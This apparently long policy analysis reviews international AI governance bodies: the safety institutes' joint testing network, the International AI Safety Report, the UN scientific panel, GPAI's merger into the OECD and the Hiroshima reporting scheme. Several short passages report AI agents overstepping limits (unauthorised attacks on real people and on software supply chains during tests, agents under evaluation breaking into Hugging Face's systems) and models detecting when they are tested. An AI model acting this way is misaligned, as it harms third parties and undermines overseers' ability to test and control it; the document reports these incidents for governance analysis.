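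The exercise produced clearer evidence on whether AI models can replace human graders. Two further models, C and D, judged every attempt, and native speakers judged the same attempts independently. Model C disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed the task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. These results, which required speakers from several countries, give institutes a reason not to save money by automating their grading, at least for agents.

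In the cybersecurity strand, institutes ran the same tests and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, lowered Model F's accuracy but hardly affected Model E's. In 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, agents had encountered faults in the testers' virtual machines. Testers who miss such faults may underestimate a model's hacking ability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

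The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. UK AISI said the purpose was to learn how to test agents, and that the results for particular models mattered less.

### What institutes did on their own

Some of the best-known tests of named models took place outside the network. According to the EA Crux Project, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, the month the network opened. Their governments had agreed in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, to run at least one joint test. Both institutes already had access to the developer, so they could run the test without the network's other eight members.

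Later tests were purely national. NIST reported that the US centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In September the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had also disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests.

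The national tests cover products that people can recognise, so a minister or a customer can act on the results. The network's third exercise identified its models only by letter, which made cooperation easier but meant outsiders could not act on the results. The cybersecurity strand also used open models, which any institute can download. Companies still arrange access to unreleased models, the most valuable thing an institute can have, with each government separately.

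### Budgets and staff

The institutes differ greatly in size. The budgets below are announced figures from different years and don't all cover the same things, so the conversions into pounds are rough.

| Institute | Announced budget | Pounds a year, roughly | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 66 million | Over 100 technical staff |
| United States | $10 million a year | 8 million | – |
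| South Korea | 10–20 billion won a year (provisional) | 5–10 million | At least 30 planned |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | 6 million | – |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 5 million | – |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | 4 million | – |
| Japan | – | – | About 23 |

On these figures, Australia's institute has about one-sixteenth of the British budget, and Britain spends about twice as much as the other five together. The UK AI Security Institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and it supports the International AI Safety Report. The American figure is the most surprising, because most leading developers are American. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* describes the centre as tiny and without a permanent head, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

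Members with small budgets still took part in the joint tests. Singapore led the larger strand of the third exercise, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for it. Translating and grading depend more on people who know the language than on computers. Money matters more for testing unreleased frontier models, because an institute has to keep up with companies that bring out new versions every few weeks. If Britain cut its budget, the network would lose its coordinator and most of the testing capacity listed in the table.

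### New governments and new names

Both founding institutes have changed name and position since 2023, but the changes went much deeper in the United States.

A Conservative government set up the British institute, and its Labour successor kept it. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean the institute would leave subjects like bias to others. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery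 of Government changes*. The institute kept testing models before release throughout these changes.

The American institute lost its original legal basis in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. His administration dropped plans to send the institute's staff to the Paris summit, and in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role more or less unchanged. It would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with developers. But its duties, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists in full, also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

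In 2026 the White House tightened its control of the centre. In April it asked the new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt seems to have been incomplete, because the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In October the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI), and the White House planned to take in three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

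The network survived, but the American role in it changed. The United States was the first chair, yet it is not among the participants listed for the second or third joint test. Trump's return can't fully explain this, since much of the work on the second test must have taken place before he took office or in his first three weeks. The Americans also stayed in the network. They hosted the San Diego meeting, and the best-practice document builds on guidance that NIST had written. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

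A government worried about catastrophe and one worried about losing a race can both see the point of measurement, which probably helps explain why the members chose it for the new name. The focus on measurement also narrowed the network's work, and of the three subjects from San Francisco, testing dominates what it has published since.

### Whether anyone has to use the results

The network is a good example of the benefit of giving a promise to people who are paid to work on it. The institutes had staff, budgets and a professional interest in better tests, so the work continued without ministers having to remember it. The threshold promise from the same week was exposed to the same changes of government, but nobody had the job of drafting a text.

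They also had the easier task. A threshold would have limited what companies may release, whereas agreeing that an evaluation should have a clear objective requires no concession from any government. These two cases don't show how much of the difference came from the staff and how much from the subject. The subject seems to matter a lot, because with the same staff and budgets the network has made little progress on risk models and has not committed its members to recognise each other's results.

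A sceptic can point to June 2026, when the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Two of its offices reportedly made the decision, and Hashim complained in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the government had no defined standards or benchmarks for deciding when a model is safe to release. The network, which included the United States, had published its agreed principles four months earlier. Those principles could not have filled the gap, because they cover how to run a test and not which result is acceptable.

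This reflects the limits of the Seoul promise more than a failure to keep it. The leaders agreed to cooperate on science, but nobody committed to act on the findings. A duty to do so would be hard to add now, because the American centre has instructions to resist foreign rules that Washington considers unnecessary.

The guidance could still gain force indirectly. The auditors that the White House accord and the Illinois law call for need a method, and the network has written one for organisations like them. The EU's AI Office could give the guidance more force, because it belongs to the network and can fine developers. If the office judged a company's model by tests that followed the guidance, the company would have to take the results seriously.

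## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Britain kept the Bletchley promise of a shared scientific account of AI risks much as the institutes kept theirs, by giving paid staff a specific job. A version of the International AI Safety Report has come out before every summit since. In 2026 a UN panel published a second international assessment of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel.

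### Who writes the Safety Report and who can object

The rules for producing the report date from February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. The nominees on the advisory panel comment on drafts and meet at least twice for each report.

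The chair and the secretariat first look for agreement among the advisers. If they can't find it, the chair decides. An adviser who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore record its dissent but can't hold up publication.

The UK government said it had drawn on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The UK left out this important step, so the Safety Report's advisers have no such vote. They also have less to disagree about because the report cannot make policy recommendations.

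Thirty-three people besides the chair wrote the second edition, according to the contributor list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisers then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to use. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses.

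Nine members of the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The UK government said in January 2025 that talks at the UN and in the network of safety institutes would inform the choice of a long-term international host to replace Britain. A year later, the British institute was still the host and the Crown still owned the report's copyright.

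| Version | Planned for | Published | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | April–June 2024 | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full edition | October–December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Paris |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | – | October 2025 | New Delhi |
| Second Key Update, on risk management | – | November 2025 | New Delhi |
| Second full edition | Early 2026 | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi |

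The first full edition came out about four weeks after the date set in the 2024 rules. The Key Updates are short reports on what has changed since the last full edition.

### Why it came out on time

This arrangement made delivery likely. Bengio had to produce one document, so anyone could see whether it existed. Its deadline was tied to the next summit, where ministers would expect to discuss it. Britain supplied the staff, and the other countries did not have to agree on policy or even on the text. The risk thresholds also had a summit deadline, but there was nobody to write them.

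Splitting the first report into two versions helped too, because a shorter text was enough for Seoul.

The United States declined to back the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report came out anyway. In July 2025, the UK government's page for the report listed a lawyer from the US Commerce Department among the advisers. The second edition's list has nominees from all the other countries and organisations, but none from the United States. If the text had needed every government's approval, Washington could have delayed or weakened it.

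The report is only one case, so it can't show which feature mattered most. Bengio's reputation probably made it easier to recruit more than a hundred experts. Like the institutes' work on testing, the report was easier to deliver than thresholds because it required so little of governments.

### How the UN panel came about

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The plan for the panel in the Global Digital Compact had come from an advisory body to the Secretary-General. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It may also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its findings should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel presents its annual report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

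More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, with at most two from any one country. The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but it approved the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. Two Americans are nevertheless among the 40, since members serve as individuals, not for their governments. Their term runs until February 2029.

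In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. A UN office for digital technologies coordinates the support staff, some of whom come from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July, but the panel published a preliminary one. Like Bengio's team in 2024, it met its deadline with a first version and left the fuller work for later.

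So a scientific body can deliver on time without a single host government, but it still needs funding. The panel's support staff thank Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". This support is a fragile basis for a permanent body, especially while the UN is short of money.

### How the two assessments differ

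| | International AI Safety Report, second edition | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Subject | "Emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | A chair commissioned by the UK, and 33 writers | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Disagreement | The chair has ultimate responsibility; the 2024 rules let advisers record dissent | Broad consensus; no member has to endorse every point |
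| Support | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff, with money from three governments and a fund |
| First audience | Ministers at the New Delhi summit | All 193 UN member states, before the Global Dialogue in Geneva |
| Length | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |

The UN panel's wider subject lets it cover problems that a report on frontier risks would probably leave out. In one of its examples, machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". The panel also covers successes, such as an AI system in India that has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. It attributes the results partly to clinics that were already there to follow up with patients.

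The two groups of experts reach very similar main conclusions about the most capable models. Both find that capabilities are improving faster than the means to manage them, and that models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable. Both also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. The UN panel focuses more on who controls the technology, and estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

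### Whether the two bodies duplicate each other

The Safety Report and the UN panel share some senior people. Besides Bengio, at least three of the panel's 40 members have advised on the Safety Report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers for the second edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee to that advisory panel was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the scientific panel's staff. Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN report. But none of the second edition's 33 writers is on the UN panel, so two largely separate groups are reading and summarising the research.

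The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel rely on some of the same evidence. The panel's reference list includes the report's second edition, entered twice by mistake, and its first Key Update. These are three of 386 entries, but they support some central points, including the evidence dilemma and the fact that companies largely decide which safety data outsiders see. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden say that the panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. A second panel can't correct for that if it has no better access to the models than the first.

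The Safety Report's team tried to prevent duplication. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the second edition, and Bengio wrote in the foreword that a narrower scope would help the report complement the UN panel. Yet the UN panel's report also covers all eight kinds of risk that have their own section in the second edition, from cyberattacks to effects on jobs, though sometimes only briefly.

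The UN's FAQ calls the panel "the first global scientific body" devoted to AI and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". It does not name the Safety Report, but that is the obvious comparison. The contrast is out of date, because the Safety Report already had two full editions and two updates when the panel first met. The word "global" is easier to defend, because the panel answers to an assembly of 193 states and the Safety Report began with about thirty.

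In September 2026 the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI overlapped further with the Safety Report's. The panel had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its briefs, but its first was on loss of control, which has its own section in the Safety Report's second edition. The brief responded to an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

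Publishing it made sense because the incident happened after the Safety Report's second edition and world leaders were about to meet in New York. But Bengio's other team could have covered the same incident in a Key Update. No rule determines which body should respond to such an event, so the choice depends largely on who acts first.

### The case for having both

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credited the Safety Report with achieving a lot quickly but noted its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A government that was not invited to Bletchley has more reason to trust a panel whose members it helped appoint, and it can read the panel's summary in any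 of the UN's six official languages.

Wider membership has not won the support of the United States, the country that matters most for frontier AI. China voted for the UN panel, but it also has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, so the UN panel wasn't needed to involve China.

A better argument for having two bodies is that governments would not depend on a single host. Britain could end the Safety Report by withdrawing its staff, and readers in other countries may suspect that British priorities shape it. With two bodies, governments would still have a regular assessment if either sponsor lost interest.

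But the UN panel has its own problems with independence. Tucker and colleagues object that it names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, doesn't publish members' declarations of interests, and doesn't explain how it decides when members disagree. One of the group, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she isn't an opponent of the idea. The UN would reply that members have to disclose their interests and that no official approves the findings. The lack of official approval addresses political editing, but readers still can't see the disclosures.

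They also can't tell where the 40 experts differed. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel from claims that it exaggerates, but its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus.

The panel's July report describes the AI summits and other existing forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. That may be right, but the panel's support staff work for a UN office with its own policy mandate, so the suggestion would be more convincing from scientists outside the UN.

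The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested involving governments more closely, through an advisory council that could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. The UN instead let governments vote on the panel's members but not on the text. The Safety Report's experience suggests that the UN's design is better for delivery, since no group of states can hold up the findings.

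### The cost of having both

Having two assessments takes up more of the experts' time. The UN panel's members fitted their meetings around their ordinary jobs, and Bengio was responsible for two major reports within five months.

Scheduling could be a bigger problem in 2027. The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Both full editions of the Safety Report came out about two weeks before a summit, and the Geneva summit opens on 21 June. If the next edition follows that pattern, officials will receive two long assessments about a month apart, and many of the same specialists will have two sets of drafts to review.

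The IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, and the equivalent body on biodiversity takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. AI changes too quickly for such long cycles, but a yearly cycle leaves reviewers little time for checking. The think tank says the UN panel's thematic briefs get even less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

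Conflicting messages are a smaller problem so far, because the two groups agree on so much. The UN panel reported in July that conversational AI had more than a billion weekly users, while the Safety Report had put the figure for the leading systems at 700 million or more in February. Growth, different definitions or both could explain the gap. A government that wanted to delay could still cite such differences as a sign that experts disagree.

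Conversely, if the two reports reach the same conclusion, a minister might treat that as independent confirmation, even though the same person helps to lead both and one cites the other. Their agreement is still some evidence, because 39 other people accepted the UN panel's text, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

### Who has used the reports

Officials have received and promoted the International AI Safety Report. Ministers in Seoul included a paragraph about the interim version in their statement. Britain's then technology secretary sent the first full edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee on the day it came out (Kyle, 2025). Australia's industry department presents the second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, on its website. At the New Delhi summit, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the director of the UK AI Security Institute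 discussed that edition with Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also lists the first edition of the Safety Report as further reading in a brief on deception by AI systems, according to the United Nations University. The scientific panel's use of the term "evidence dilemma", for which it cites the second edition, is the clearest sign that the Safety Report has changed how another international body describes the problem.

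These are all examples of people reading, recommending or citing a report. None of them shows that a government made a different decision because of it. A law can draw on a report without citing it, so some influence may be unrecorded. The UN panel's report has had only five months to influence anything.

India comes closest to testing whether officials who know and endorse the evidence will act on it. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition of the Safety Report in which he picked out "dangerous capability thresholds" as one of the practical approaches it highlighted. He was also a leading figure in the summit that opened in New Delhi two weeks later, but the summit set no thresholds.

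## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger into the OECD

Among the AI bodies, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the best test of whether administrative overhead prevents delivery. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, and it divided its work between two national centres, a secretariat, several committees and about 150 experts. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has one chair with the final say and one government that supplies most of the staff. By the end of 2023 GPAI's members could not agree on terms for hosting the secretariat, and in July 2024 they merged the partnership with the AI work of the OECD in Paris.

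### What Canada and France wanted

Canada and France first proposed an "International Panel on AI", modelled on the UN's climate panel. In 2018 they wanted a single institution to study AI policy questions and advise governments, according to Andrew Wyckoff's Brookings commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Wyckoff used to run the OECD's science and technology directorate.

The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration insisted on a new name because it wanted no association with climate change. It also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD.

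GPAI's members never settled what the partnership was for. Its experts expected to make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that officials should make policy at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out.

### The bodies between an idea and a user

GPAI's top body was a council with a ministerial and an executive level. It set the direction and made all major decisions, including those on new members, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. A steering committee and the secretariat were below it. The experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. CEIMIA, a nonprofit in Montreal, supported the first two groups, and the French research institute Inria supported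 the other two from Paris. In December 2023 the members added a third centre in Tokyo for generative AI.

A project had a working group to develop the idea and a centre to find money and partners and manage the work. Above them were the full group of experts, the steering committee and the two levels of the council, making six bodies in all, though not every project needed a decision from each.

The Global Partnership on AI was weakest at the last step, getting its finished tools to ministries. Governments had kept policymaking for other forums, so there was no set process for passing the tools on. Wyckoff adds that members other than Canada and France felt little ownership, because the two founders' centres organised all the substantive work.

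In September 2023, CEIMIA and Inria tried to involve governments earlier by holding a two-day workshop in Montreal, where officials and experts drew up projects together. Nearly 110 people came, including 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates from 18 countries. The workshop produced a list of projects with outline work plans, but the projects still needed funding.

### Money, staff and results

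CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) gives the most detailed figures. By March 2024 the Montreal centre had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into 28 projects, some for GPAI and some of its own, and had attracted more than C$7.7 million in outside contributions. The projects had produced 50 deliverables, of which CEIMIA classed 34 as applied. That comes to about C$70,000 of seed money per deliverable, or C$224,000 including the outside contributions.

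Britain was the largest outside contributor, giving C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts and C$2.1 million for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a demonstration of privacy-enhancing technology, which lets organisations use data without exposing it.

The partnership did produce work, at least in Montreal, but it is less clear whether governments used it. CEIMIA reported that it had met or exceeded its own performance indicators in the same year that GPAI's members failed to agree on how to continue. Wyckoff saw "a dearth of useful outputs" and thought GPAI's clearest success was diplomatic, its growth from 15 members to 29. Neither assessment is independent, since CEIMIA was evaluating itself and Wyckoff had led the part of the OECD whose AI work competed with GPAI's and then absorbed it.

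Wyckoff's account also makes it hard to blame overhead alone, because funding was uncertain. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work. Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The partnership might have done much better with the same six bodies and stable funding, or with a clear task.

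The evidence of overhead is stronger when GPAI and the OECD are considered together. Of GPAI's 28 member countries, 22 also belonged to the OECD, which ran its own AI programme with a separate committee of officials and network of experts. The OECD had one secretariat for that programme and another for GPAI. The two networks had ten expert groups between them, including one on "data governance" and one on "AI data and privacy". Ministries in those 22 countries had two sets of papers to read on much the same subject.

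### How the merger came about

The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat ran until December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the old terms for six months, until 30 June 2024. A working group, which initially had 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. It offered a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and combining GPAI with the OECD's AI work. The executive council chose the second option in March and approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to comment, and silence counted as approval, according to the concept note by GPAI (2024).

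The merger also reversed a promise. In December 2023, GPAI's ministers declared their dedication to strengthening its "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, again in New Delhi, they issued a declaration (GPAI, 2024) that recalled this pledge and announced a partnership with the OECD, under which GPAI kept its name but gave up much of its independence.

The concept note listed "reducing costs and duplication" and wider participation by countries and experts among the reasons for the merger. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business (2024) that the merger gave AI policy "an institutional home" and should make it cheaper for developing countries to join.

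| | Before the merger | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 46 countries and the EU |
| Governing bodies | Ministerial council, executive council, steering committee | Council, plenary, steering group |
| Experts | About 150 in four groups, beside a separate OECD network with six | More than 500 in one community |
| Secretariat | One for GPAI and one for the OECD's own AI work | One |
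| Centres | Montreal and Paris, with Tokyo to follow | All three, still with national funding |
| Use of the GPAI name | The council took all major decisions | The plenary has to approve each output by consensus |

GPAI has as many governing bodies as before, but the merger ended the parallel structure at the OECD, a real gain for the 22 countries that were in both. The merged body is still somewhat cumbersome. Its first steering group had sixteen seats for governments or the EU, plus seats for the three centres, the co-chairs of all ten expert groups, and representatives of business, civil society and others. The group was to meet about once a month, but it can't take decisions. The plenary takes them, at meetings held at least twice a year or in writing between sessions.

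### What the merged body has done

Membership has hardly grown since the merger, despite hopes that it would. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, and the current list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* adds only Malta and Saudi Arabia. Senegal is still the only African member, although Plonk had called Africa a focus. New members pay €20,000 a year, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most governments. They also have to adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show that they actively promote responsible AI, and nominate qualified experts. Every existing member has to agree to admit them.

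The centres have kept working. According to CEIMIA, a workshop in Tokyo in May 2025 drew over 170 experts and officials from 40 countries. The 2026 work plan includes nine of the centres' projects, such as a mentoring programme for teams putting responsible AI into practice and a network of laboratories that study AI in the workplace, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The secretariat's projects are closer to the OECD's usual work: an AI policy toolkit for governments, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and analysis of AI agents. The catalogue also feeds into the shared tools promised at the New Delhi summit.

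These are outputs, but not all of them resulted from the merger. The OECD's best-known AI product of the period, the reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code, stems from a request made before the merger.

### Living, dead and "zombie" organisations

GPAI was in difficulty within four years, but its members never closed it. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020). But many of the others survive without doing much, as Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) showed for economic organisations.

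Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classified each one, year by year, as alive, a zombie or dead. An organisation was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. It was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. It was a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% of the cases were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

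Gray's explanation is that an organisation needs to attract good staff and give them enough freedom to act. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in the city where a secretariat is based. The supplement was zero in Brussels and 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Organisations in more attractive cities were more likely to be alive, and so were those whose staff had real authority. Gray controlled for the members' wealth, conflicts between them and the similarity of their interests, but these are still associations, and a city's comfort is a rough proxy for staff quality.

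The study gives less support to the idea that having many similar bodies in a region weakens or kills them. Gray expected this effect, but in her main models the number of competitors had no clear association with survival or vitality. She counted trade organisations per region, and AI officials may face a heavier load. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that having fewer bodies would make them more active.

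GPAI passes the first half of Gray's test, since it held a summit every year from 2020 to 2023. The second half, progress towards the mandate, is harder to judge because members disagreed about what the mandate was. The Montreal deliverables count as some progress if GPAI was meant to make practical tools. If it was meant to guide AI policy, it was close to a zombie from the start, because influential members had reserved that job for others.

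Gray's point about authority fits the partnership's trouble better than location does. The secretariat worked under an agreement that was about to expire, and the centres answered to their own governments. Staff left because the money was uncertain, not because of where they worked, as few officials would need extra pay to live in Paris or Montreal.

A merger also makes stagnation harder to see. The OECD will keep meeting and publishing whatever happens to GPAI, so a count of active organisations would include the OECD even if GPAI had stalled.

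### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

After its 2023 Hiroshima summit, the G7 set up a process on generative AI on time, and this led to a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, the G7's digital ministers committed to developing a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The G7 then asked the OECD to design one (G7, 2024). After a pilot that summer, the OECD launched the monitoring scheme in February 2025.

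It is a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections. They cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, who is responsible internally, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and how it helps society benefit from AI. The first version had no page limit and no set format. Organisations send their answers to the OECD, which posts them online. They are encouraged to update their answers every year.

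Thirteen companies had committed to filing reports when the scheme opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen did, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with twelve reports online by late April 2025 and Amazon's following in October. By comparison, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a safety framework. The tasks were different, though, because the Seoul text required companies to set limits on themselves, while they can answer the OECD's questions by describing what they already do.

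The OECD list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first year have filed again. The list ranges from OpenAI and Hitachi to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Promises for the second round have fared worse. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. OECD (2026) published their names and encouraged them to report by 1 September. By late November, 20 of the 55 organisations whose names can be matched had a report on the site. Mistral AI, which never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, had not filed one.

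### What the answers contain

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Readers comparing two companies may therefore find that they answered different questions.

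Much of the content was general. Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. The form was partly responsible, because many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. The developers under the most public scrutiny, which had the staff to say more, tended to link to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Brookings, which co-published the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports, but the criticism covers large companies too.

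The OECD states on the reporting site that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" companies' answers before publication, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. The G7 had asked for a way to monitor the code, but the resulting public record relies on companies to monitor themselves.

Filing mainly takes up staff time, which is hardest for small firms. They often lack policy specialists and can't see how their suppliers trained a model. Eighteen of the first 24 organisations to file had at least 250 employees. Even on the task force that helped develop the scheme, fewer than half of the 17 organisations filed. Version 2.0 of the scheme is simpler and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI.

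Several companies also told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. These are small changes, and the evidence for them is the companies' own word. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they said it would punish honesty. They have a point, since a company that admitted a weakness would lose points to one that left it out. But if nobody compares or checks the reports, a careful company gains little over a careless one that writes well.

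### A reporting scheme or a separate body

The reporting scheme has produced more visible results than GPAI did for the money and meetings it takes. It opened eleven months after the Trento promise and had produced 60 reports by November 2026. It needed no new centres or council of its own. The OECD already had the staff, and the G7 had defined the product. Officials can check in a minute whether a company has filed.

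The comparison favours the scheme partly because companies write the reports themselves, while GPAI's centres had to find partners and build something. A questionnaire also can't replace a project such as Singapore's privacy demonstration, which had to show that a technology worked. A light reporting scheme is a good substitute for a body that mainly collects and shares information, but not for one that develops tools or tests claims, because the scheme only records what others have chosen to do.

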